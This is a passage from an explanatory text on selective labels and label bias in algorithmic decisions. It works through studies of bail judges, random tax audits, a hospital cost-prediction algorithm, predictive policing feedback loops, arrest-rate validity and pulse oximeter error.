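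The strict judge's files lack outcomes for 40 of her 100 defendants, so the number who would have failed to return if all had been released could be anywhere from 12 to 52. The lenient judge's files lack only 10 outcomes, which narrows the range to between 27 and 37. Since the two sets of defendants are alike, the narrower range applies to the strict judge's defendants too.

Unlike the study of Australian loans by Coston and colleagues, this reasoning doesn't require outcomes to be missing at random. The judges can base their decisions on a defendant's manner or anything else outside the records, as long as cases were assigned to them purely at random.

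### Testing a model on a lenient judge's cases

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses a method called contraction to test whether a model would do better than a strict judge. The analyst starts with the people a more lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, ranks them by the model's predicted risk, and removes the riskiest until as many remain as the strict judge released.

| | Released | Failed to return |
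|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 60 | 12 |
| Lenient judge | 90 | 27 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 30 the model ranks riskiest | 60 | 9 |

With the same number of releases, the model's choices lead to 9 missed hearings and the strict judge's to 12.

Contraction can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter. It can't test a model that would release more than 90 people, and it leaves out the 10 the judge jailed, even if the model rates some of them as safe. The result is less reliable if the most lenient judge heard few cases or often disagreed with the model. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes to use. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using the experts' agreement in such cases, but this would be risky if they agreed because of a shared prejudice.

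*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied similar reasoning to 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Its model predicted failure to appear in court, the only risk that judges were meant to consider when setting bail under New York law. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed a further 13 per cent of defendants and had 18.7 per cent fewer missed hearings. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only a further 6.3 per cent, chosen in order of predicted risk. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their extra detentions among the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

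One objection is that the most lenient judges may be unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, in which case some of the model's measured performance would be due to their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence against this.

Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if predicted risk determined every release. Missed hearings could fall by about a quarter with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could fall by about 42 per cent with no more missed hearings. The share of the jail population that is Black or Hispanic could fall as well. These estimates go beyond contraction because they involve releasing people whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which again assumes that outcomes are missing at random. They report similar results under fairly extreme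 assumptions about what the judges knew.

A second model in the same paper predicted the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. If judges departed from their usual pattern because they had useful private information, a model without that information should do worse than the judges, but it did much better. Whatever swayed the judges in individual cases, perhaps their mood or a defendant's appearance, seems to have added more noise than information. This matters for the bias reversal described by Rambachan and Roth, which occurs only if the decision-maker's unrecorded reasons help to predict the outcome.

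### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

To find out whether judges discriminate, an analyst would like to compare defendants who would behave the same way if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) showed how to do this without knowing what any particular jailed defendant would have done. The table gives an invented example for one judge, where misconduct means missing court or being arrested again before trial.

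| If released, the defendant would | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| commit no misconduct | 63 of 70 released (90%) | 40 of 50 released (80%) |
| commit misconduct | 15 of 30 released (50%) | 20 of 50 released (40%) |
| *All defendants* | *78 of 100 released* | *60 of 100 released* |

The overall gap in release rates is 18 percentage points, but among people who would behave the same way it is 10. The other 8 points arise because more people in group B would commit misconduct.

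The court knows how many people the judge released in each cell (63, 15, 40 and 20), but not the totals, because it never learns what the jailed defendants would have done. It could calculate the totals if it knew the share of each group who would commit misconduct if released, here 30 and 50 per cent. When the court assigns cases to judges at random, these shares are the same for every judge.

Arnold and colleagues define a judge's discrimination as

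(1 − m)g₀ + mg₁,

where g₀ is the gap in release rates among people who would commit no misconduct, g₁ is the gap among those who would, and m is the share of all defendants who would. In the example both gaps are 10 points, so the result is 10 whatever m is.

A judge who released everyone would reveal the missing shares directly. New York has no such judge, so Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who committed misconduct, separately by race, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent. Of the two judges at the start of this section, one releases 60 per cent of defendants, and 20 per cent of those released fail to return. The other releases 90 per cent, of whom 30 per cent fail to return. A straight line through these two points reaches 33 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent, which is within the range of 27 to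 37 per cent calculated above.

The real data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants whose cases came up in the same court at the same time. The table shows three estimates of how much of that gap was due to discrimination, each using a different way of extending the trend. The local linear method gives the most weight to judges with release rates close to the point being estimated.

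| Trend | White defendants' risk | Black defendants' risk | Gap due to discrimination | Share of the 6.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points | 79% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points | 79% |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points | 62% |

Arnold and colleagues use the last and lowest figure as their main estimate. By that estimate, 87 per cent of judges discriminated against Black defendants.

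Adjusting for criminal history and type of charge would lower the estimate from 4.2 to 3.5 points. Arnold and colleagues deliberately don't adjust for these features, because a judge can discriminate through them. For example, a judge might be harsh on a charge that is more common among Black defendants but doesn't predict misconduct.

The estimates also indicate how poorly the records of released defendants represent all defendants. About 27 per cent of released white defendants and 33 per cent of released Black defendants committed misconduct, compared with estimates of 35 and 44 per cent for all defendants in each group. A model that treated released defendants as typical would therefore underestimate the risk for both groups, and slightly more for Black defendants. Including criminal records and charges in the model should remove part of this error, since judges rely on them in release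 decisions.

The remaining 38 per cent of the racial gap reflects differences in misconduct risk, which may themselves result from discrimination. Arnold and colleagues mention heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods and discrimination in housing and work as possible causes. Their method takes the differences as given and measures only the judges' contribution.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use the same approach to audit an algorithm in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. A court can run an algorithm on every defendant and count how many it would release, but it can't observe how many of those would commit misconduct if released, because judges jailed some of them. The analyst needs to know each group's average risk and how closely the algorithm's recommendations follow actual misconduct in that group, and can estimate both by comparing judges. In New York, an algorithm trained without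 data on race still recommended release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

### Stricter standards for one group

Judges can treat equally risky defendants differently without being prejudiced. They may rely on accurate predictions based on group averages, which economists call statistical discrimination, or they may hold one group to a stricter standard.

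An analyst can tell these apart by looking at marginal defendants, those whom a slightly stricter judge would have jailed. In the two-judge example, suppose the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. Her 30 additional releases account for 15 additional missed hearings, so the marginal defendants fail to return at a rate of 50 per cent. If the rate were 60 per cent among marginal white defendants and 40 per cent among marginal Black defendants, the judges would be accepting more risk from white defendants. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2017) uses a test based on this idea, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker.

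*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* estimates misconduct rates of 65.1 per cent for marginal white defendants and 57.6 per cent for marginal Black defendants. The difference of 7.4 points has a standard error of 3.8, so the evidence for a stricter standard for Black defendants is only moderately strong. The paper also finds statistical discrimination, because Black defendants had a higher average risk. Judges' information about Black defendants was about 30 per cent less precise. This narrowed the gap in release rates, because judges with poor information rely more on the group's average risk, which was low enough for release.

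Loan applications allow similar studies when a lender assigns them to its staff roughly at random. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), by Dobbie, Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, compares the profits on marginal loans to different groups at a high-cost lender in Britain. It finds bias against immigrants and older applicants when it uses long-run profit, the measure the firm preferred, but none when it uses a short-run measure by which the firm assessed its loan examiners. The examiners may therefore have been pursuing the goal the firm set for them rather than acting on dislike of these applicants. A model trained on the short-run measure could undervalue the same groups even if every label were accurate.

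### Checking the assumptions

All these comparisons require that chance decides who handles each case. New York's courts rotate judges between shifts, and most defendants appear soon after arrest, so lawyers have little opportunity to choose a judge. Arnold and colleagues checked whether defendants' recorded characteristics predicted the leniency of their judge. They found no significant relationship in joint tests, although the result was closer to significance for Black defendants (p = 0.10) than for white defendants (p = 0.30). Such tests cannot rule out sorting on characteristics that were not recorded.

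For the method to work, the judge must also affect misconduct only through the decision to release. This condition could fail if the amount of bail changed how people behaved after paying it, but previous studies in similar settings found no such effect. When Arnold and colleagues counted only release without bail as release, discrimination still explained about 55 per cent of the racial gap.

Extending a trend beyond the data is an obvious weakness, since the most lenient judges might not follow the pattern of the rest. Arnold and colleagues offer three replies:

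- Without any trend line, the outcomes at a release rate of 90 per cent still place discrimination between 4 and 7 points. At a release rate of 80 per cent the range is 2 to 9.
- If white defendants' risk is 34.6 per cent, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6 per cent for there to be no discrimination on average. That difference is nearly twice the largest one they estimated.
- They repeated the exercise with misconduct predicted from defendants' records, which they could calculate for everyone, jailed or not. The extended trends came close to the known averages, though the margin of error for the local linear trend narrowly excluded the true figure for white defendants.

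Tests based on marginal cases often also assume that judges rank defendants in the same order, so that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would. If the lenient judge jails some people the strict judge would release, subtracting one judge's results from the other's doesn't isolate the lenient judge's additional releases. The New York data contradict this assumption. Judges with similar release rates had different rates of misconduct among the defendants they released, even after allowing for chance, which suggests that some judges are better at recognising risk. Arnold and colleagues used a model that allows for such differences in skill to make their estimates for marginal defendants, and imposing a common ranking gave broadly similar results. Their main estimate of discrimination doesn't require a common ranking, but it could be wrong if skill changed with leniency in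 a way the fitted trend missed.

Finally, re-arrest may be the wrong outcome to measure. Police may be quicker to re-arrest Black people, which would exaggerate their risk and lead the method to understate discrimination. Arnold and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates.

Hospitals seldom have anything like the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, consider medical records that count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test women less often for heart disease, the records will understate how many women have it. Chang and Wiens repeatedly estimate the untested patients' outcomes and retrain the model on those estimates. In simulations and in a task based on real patient records, this reduced the difference in performance between groups without reducing the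 model's overall accuracy. Instead of relying on random assignment, they assume that, once the recorded features are known, group membership affects who gets tested but not who is ill. The records alone can't confirm this assumption, which Favier and colleagues call "We're All Equal".

### Exploration in hiring

An employer can learn about the kinds of applicants it usually rejects by interviewing some of them. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman designed a screening algorithm that does this by favouring applicants whose chances are more uncertain. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted 10 per cent chance of earning a job offer after an interview. The employer has interviewed many people like the first, so the true figure is probably between 8 and 12 per cent. It has interviewed few people like the second, whose chance could be anywhere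 from 2 to 18 per cent. An ordinary model would rank the two equally, but this algorithm would select the second.

Li, Raymond and Bergman tested the idea on applications for professional jobs at a large American company. The exploring algorithm selected a better and more diverse group of candidates than the company did. A conventional model trained on past interviews also selected better candidates, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. The company had no outcomes for applicants it never interviewed, so this study too had to estimate them, partly by comparing applicants who by chance had stricter screeners with those who had more lenient ones.

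### Random tax audits

Random audits provide outcomes without extrapolation. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines a random sample of tax returns almost line by line, in addition to its far more numerous audits of returns it suspects contain errors. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014, along with about 148 million returns and 780,000 ordinary audits for the 2014 tax year.

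The IRS doesn't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They used these probabilities in two ways to get a lower and an upper limit for the racial difference in audit rates. North Carolina voter records, which include race, supported the assumptions behind the limits. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

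Most of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The IRS uses software that does not use race to choose most of the claimants it audits. Black claimants were more likely to be audited than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to calculate what would happen if the IRS ranked claimants differently but audited the same share of them. The table uses the method that gives the lower limit for the racial difference.

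| How the IRS selects claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows marked "actual" show what selection would look like with perfect predictions. The IRS couldn't select this way, because it learns the amounts only after an audit.

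The direction of the racial gap depends on which kind of error the IRS targets. The claimants who underreport the most tax tend to hide business income and are disproportionately not Black. Auditors found mistakes about which children a person may claim, which lead to overclaimed credits, on about 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns and 16 per cent of others'. Public documents describe the main audit programme for these claimants as a search for people who don't qualify for credits. Selecting returns by predicted overclaims also comes close to reproducing the actual audit rates, so the choice of target probably explains much of the gap.

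Prediction errors seem to widen the gap. If the IRS could rank claimants by their actual overclaims, the gap would be 1.1 percentage points, but ranking them by predicted overclaims raises it to 1.8. One possible reason is that some features are less informative for Black taxpayers. For example, the birth certificates of children they claim are more likely to lack information about the father, which makes it harder for the IRS to verify a claim.

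In the short term, changing the target would make the same number of audits cost nearly ten times as much, because an audit costs the IRS about $370 when a claimant has substantial business income and about $23 otherwise. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the additional tax detected would far exceed the additional cost, although the IRS might have to audit fewer claimants at first.

The random audits show that Black claimants more often claim children in error, but they don't show why. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because people can't claim the child of an unmarried partner they live with, even if they help support that child. In such cases the audit label is correct under the tax rules, but it records the family's legal situation rather than an intention to cheat.

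## Checking a label against a second measurement

Lenient judges and random audits supply outcomes that would otherwise be missing, but they don't help if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what the model is meant to predict. A researcher can check for this problem by measuring the same people a second way and seeing whether the gap between the two measures differs by group.

In the earlier example of the clerk, a lender's files showed 75 repayments per 100 loans in group A and 60 in group B. Bank statements could show whether that difference was an error. They could also reveal an error that affects both groups in the same proportion. If the statements show 80 repayments in group A and 64 in group B, the clerk missed one in 16 repayments in each group.

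### What a measure is meant to capture

Few labels can be checked against a record as reliable as a bank statement. Need for medical care, teaching ability and risk of crime are constructs, like the qualities in Friedler and colleagues' construct space, which researchers have to infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach argue in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the number used to measure it.

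A measure should first be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing has changed. A model that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores gave one New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measure should also have construct validity, meaning that it captures what it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree.

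| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | Income places a chief executive above a barista in social position |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth and education |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher gets a low score despite excellent reviews |
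| Discriminant | Does it also pick up a different construct? | Health costs reflect access to care as well as need |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Predicted costs should track patients' health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded expectations? | People of lower social position should have worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Ranking patients by cost affects who gets extra care |

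Comparing a label with a second measurement mainly tests convergent validity, and the test is only as good as the second measure. Jacobs and Wallach warn that scores from Compas, an American tool for predicting reoffending, would probably agree with scores from other tools that also use arrests to represent crime. This agreement would not be evidence that any of the tools measures crime.

### Health costs and health needs

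American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their medical records.

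The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues checked the cost label against illness as a second measurement. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in White patients with the same score.

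Yet the software predicted cost accurately. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Testing the software only against its own label, cost, would have revealed little sign of racial bias.

The problem was that spending did not reflect illness equally for Black and White patients. Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions on average (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12 per cent more. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less.

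Noise alone can't explain both the difference in illness at equal scores and the difference in costs at equal illness. An imprecise score can seem to underrate the sicker group even if the label is sound, because patients with the same score will tend to differ in the direction of their group's average. But by the same reasoning, an imprecise count of illnesses would make Black patients look more expensive than White patients with the same count, when in fact they cost less.

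Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover was not the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and to relations between patients and doctors. In a randomised trial they cite, Black patients accepted more recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Some researchers attribute Black patients' lower trust in medicine partly to the Tuskegee study, in which the US government left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades.

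### What changed with a different label

The best-known figure from this research is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated it in a simulation, replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance.

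A more realistic test was to train new models on different labels. Of the patients ranked in the top 3 per cent, 14.1 per cent were Black when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, though the simulated effect was much larger. As expected, the model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3 per cent accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model.

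Doctors had the final say over enrolment and could have corrected the scores. The next table compares the patients who enrolled, 1.3 per cent of the sample, with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| How the programme fills its places | Share of Black patients |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores, at actual enrolment rates | 18.3% |
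| Most predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Most predicted illness overall | 29.2% |

Actual enrolment was close to what random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced, so the doctors corrected little of the bias.

Whether these data have statistical or historical bias depends on what the hospital wants to know. If it wants to know who is ill, cost mismeasures illness, and the error is larger for Black patients. If it wants to forecast its spending, the cost records are correct, and they reflect a health system that spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable label because saving money was one of the programme's aims. They add that such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, which suggests another possible label, the avoidable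 cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

### Drug arrests and drug use

Arrests are an indirect measure of crime, much as costs are of illness. An arrest usually requires an offence, but the police must also find out about it and decide to act. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested how far police records of drug crime differ from drug use.

Their second measurement was a national health survey that asks people about drug use. They combined it with an artificial population matching the demographics of Oakland, California, to estimate the number of drug users in each small square of the city. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but recorded drug arrests were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas.

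Lum and Isaac then fed the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm models crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with each one making others nearby more likely for a while. For each day of 2011, it marked the squares with the highest predicted drug crime. If police had followed these predictions, Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, although drug use was roughly equal according to the survey.

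The study examines what the algorithm would have done. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, points out that the study used no PredPol predictions and that the company did not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replies that drugs were a useful test because a survey existed for comparison. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020 and Oakland banned predictive policing in January 2021.

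A more serious objection is that the survey estimates locate drug users at home, while people may use drugs elsewhere. Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession. A map of users' homes is a weaker guide to the other incidents, such as sales. The estimates also apply national patterns to local demographics, so they would miss a neighbourhood where drug use was unusually common for its population.

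Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* describes the bias that interested Lum as "just the ordinary statistical kind". This classification is right if the records are meant to show where drug crime occurs, because they show it inaccurately. The bias is still statistical even if racial prejudice helped determine where the police patrolled.

### How patrols produce their own evidence

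A crime forecast can make police records worse if police find more crime wherever they are sent. When Lum and Isaac added 20 per cent more crimes in the targeted squares and fed them back into the algorithm, the predicted difference in crime between those squares and the rest of the city kept growing.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the process with a simple model, an urn containing red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball and sends the only police officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the ball goes back into the urn with a new one of the same colour.

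Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. Crime is nearly equal, so B should get about 52 per cent of the visits. But if n is the number of balls for an area and λ its crime rate, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

λ_B n_B / (λ_A n_A + λ_B n_B).

When B has half the balls, it receives 52.4 per cent of the new ones, and when it has 60 per cent, it receives 62.3 per cent. B's share of the new balls is always higher than its current share, so in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the crime rates are equal, the split settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls, and new data does not correct it towards an even split.

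Reports from residents slow this process because they add crimes to the records even when no officer is there. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports do not remove the error as long as the records also include crimes that police discover and the areas have different crime rates.

One remedy is to discard a share of the crimes that officers discover in each area, in proportion to how often they visit it. Suppose an officer goes to area A on 90 days and area B on 10, and finds a crime on half the visits to each. The records will show 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. Dropping 90 per cent of A's and 10 per cent of B's leaves an expected 4.5 for each, which correctly indicates equal rates. The method changes only the input to the forecasting software.

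Ensign and colleagues tested this with the Oakland data. One pair of areas had 609 and 7 past incidents on record, but the survey-based estimates implied 3.69 and 2.36 drug crimes a day. A split proportionate to those estimates would send 61 per cent of the police to the first area. When the urn model used only crimes discovered by police, it eventually sent all the police there. With the correction, it came close to the right split, and PredPol's algorithm fluctuated around that split, though still erratically.

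The correction deals with where officers look, which is a sampling problem. It assumes that officers record crime at its true rate in every area they visit. If they search harder or overlook more crime in one area than in others, the records left after the correction are still wrong, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution may then fail.

### Violent offences show a different gap

Researchers often regard arrests for violence as a fairer measure than drug arrests, because victims report many violent crimes and police have less discretion over whether to act. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. They looked at whether the likelihood of arrest varied with the offender's recorded race.

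| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, a smaller share of known offences leads to arrest when the offender is Black than when the offender is White. This is the opposite of the pattern in Oakland's drug records. Adjusting all arrest data on the assumption that they overstate Black people's offending would therefore make the robbery and assault labels less accurate.

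Much of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, police made an arrest in 54 per cent, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but pooling the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. A model trained on arrests from both places would tend to underestimate reoffending in Memphis.

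A lower arrest rate doesn't necessarily mean that a group is treated well. Most violent crime in the data occurs between people of the same race, so one explanation that Fogliato and colleagues discuss is that police put less effort into cases with Black victims. Another is that Black communities, after long experience of heavy policing and misconduct, are less willing to help with investigations. The data aren't enough to determine how much either contributes. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the remaining association between race and arrest changed in size and even direction depending on which incidents they included.

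The second measurement also comes from the police. According to a national survey, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019, so an analysis of incidents known to the police leaves out most offences. Arrest rates also don't show whether officers arrested the right person. The racial make-up of violent offenders, as described by victims in survey responses, roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. This supports the view that these arrests are fairly balanced overall, but the two could also match because errors in opposite directions for different places or crimes cancel out.

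### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding a feature can make an algorithm worse when the label is a biased proxy. Developers usually assume that adding a feature can only help, since an algorithm can give unhelpful features no weight.

Suppose two areas each have 200 residents. In each area, 100 residents commit an offence every year and 100 never do. Police catch half the offenders in the area they patrol heavily and a fifth in the other.

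| | Heavy policing | Light policing |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested last year | 50 | 20 |
| Not arrested last year | 150 | 180 |
| Of those not arrested, will offend this year | 50 (33%) | 80 (44%) |
| Of those not arrested, will be arrested this year | 25 (17%) | 16 (9%) |

A clean record is stronger evidence that someone doesn't offend in the heavily policed area, because an offender there is less likely to have escaped arrest. Residents there with clean records are therefore less likely to offend than people with clean records elsewhere, but more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests that uses both the record and the area will wrongly rate them as the higher risk. A model that uses only the record will rate everyone with a clean record equally, so it predicts arrests less accurately but offending more accurately.

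Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy used as the label, Z the extra feature and X the other features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the prediction is a linear function of Z, leaving Z out gives predictions of Y that are at least as accurate whenever

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X).

Among people who are otherwise alike, the feature goes up with the proxy and down with the truth, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice that more information is better holds.

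A developer can calculate the right-hand side from the data, but the left-hand side involves the outcome nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated the problem with 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county, using real rearrests as the label and simulating the offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of offending if people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, and worsened predictions if they offended sufficiently more. Because the offending was simulated, the exercise doesn't show which assumption is true.

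Using an artificial copy of the patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, researchers trained two models to predict cost, then checked them against a second measurement, the number of chronic diseases each patient had the next year. One model used 150 features. The other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past costs. Whatever the number of places in the programme, the smaller model found more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients. Both models were trained on the wrong label, but the smaller one could predict high costs only from signs of illness. A hospital that can't replace a poor label may therefore be able to reduce the harm by removing features.

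### Readings that depend on skin colour

Features can have the same kind of error as labels. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can affect the reading. Doctors can check the reading against a sample of arterial blood, which is more accurate but requires a needle.

In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken within ten minutes of them. Among University of Michigan patients whose oximeter showed an apparently safe oxygen saturation of 92 to 96 per cent, the blood test showed a saturation below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of Black patients and 3.6 per cent of White patients. Data from other hospitals showed a similar gap. The comparison covers only patients sick enough for a doctor to order the blood test, so the rates may differ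 among healthier people.

A model that uses oximeter readings will tend to underestimate how ill some Black patients are, even if every label is correct. Later research on Covid-19 linked the error to delays in recognising that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for treatment. In its 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to test oximeters on at least two people with dark skin, or 15 per cent of participants if that was more. In January 2025 the agency proposed larger studies with a wider range of skin tones.

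### Illnesses that nobody tested for

Sometimes the reason the second measurement is missing also biases the label. For example, the medical records mentioned earlier count untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) calls differences in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship". When the groups have equal risk, the group that doctors test less often is undertested, and its labels are more biased.

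Suppose 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have heart disease, and doctors test 16 of the sick men but only 10 of the sick women. Even if the test makes no mistakes, the data will show heart disease in 16 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women. A model trained on this data may recommend fewer women for testing, and heart disease in the women it leaves out will again go unrecorded.

Labelling untested patients as disease-free resembles counting every refused loan applicant as a defaulter, except that the assumed label is favourable. The developer could train only on tested patients, but Chang and Wiens note that this may discard much of the data and produce a model that doesn't work for untested patients. Patients whose symptoms never lead to a test, like applicants a lender never accepts, have no outcomes to learn from, so the hospital would have to test some of them.

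### When the second measure is biased too

A flawed second measure can still be useful if its errors have a different source from those of the first. A credit bureau's files would be a poor check on the lender's clerk, because the bureau gets its information from the lender. If the clerk recorded 60 repayments instead of 75, the bureau would have 60 as well, so comparing the two records would not reveal the error.

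It also helps to work out which way the second measure is likely to err. The count of chronic conditions that Obermeyer and colleagues used depends on doctors' diagnoses, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94). If fewer visits meant more undiagnosed illness, the true difference in health at a given score would be larger than the one they found, which would strengthen their conclusion.

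The direction of the survey's likely bias in Oakland is unknown, since residents of heavily policed areas might be more afraid than others to admit drug use. Even if true drug use in those areas were twice the survey estimate, that would account for only a factor of two in a roughly 200-fold difference. Lum and Isaac also argue that people have more reason to hide drug use from the police than from a health survey. In her reply on the HRDAG site, Lum points out that the finding about feedback does not depend on the survey, because sending police where they find more crime would distort even records that were representative to begin with.

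The quality of the second measure matters much more for smaller gaps. The 2-point difference in arrest rates for rape could easily disappear or reverse if victims report different shares of the offences by Black and White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest combining police data with victim surveys and offenders' own accounts, but studies of offenders' accounts have mostly covered young people in a few places.

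Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for a small group when it would be too expensive to collect it for everyone. The group may be too small to train a model, but it can still show which features to leave out. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used a small sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, to compare three possible labels: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. If nobody can collect the true outcome, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the choice of features stays the same.

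A second measurement cannot settle a disagreement about what the label should measure. The hospital programme was based on the assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care, and a more accurate count of illnesses would not show whether that is true. Another appointment may do little for some very sick patients but prevent a crisis for some with fewer conditions. To find out, the hospital would have to decide which improvements count as a benefit and compare similar patients inside and outside the programme.

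## Systems trained on past human decisions

Some organisations build a system from their own staff's earlier decisions, so the system can learn any prejudice in those decisions. Most public evidence of this comes from official inquiries and journalism. A well-documented case can show that this happened, and sometimes how, but not how common it is. Cases become public when someone complains, leaks information or obtains records, and nobody counts the systems that went unexamined. Most of the welfare cases below are Dutch, perhaps because journalists looked hardest there.

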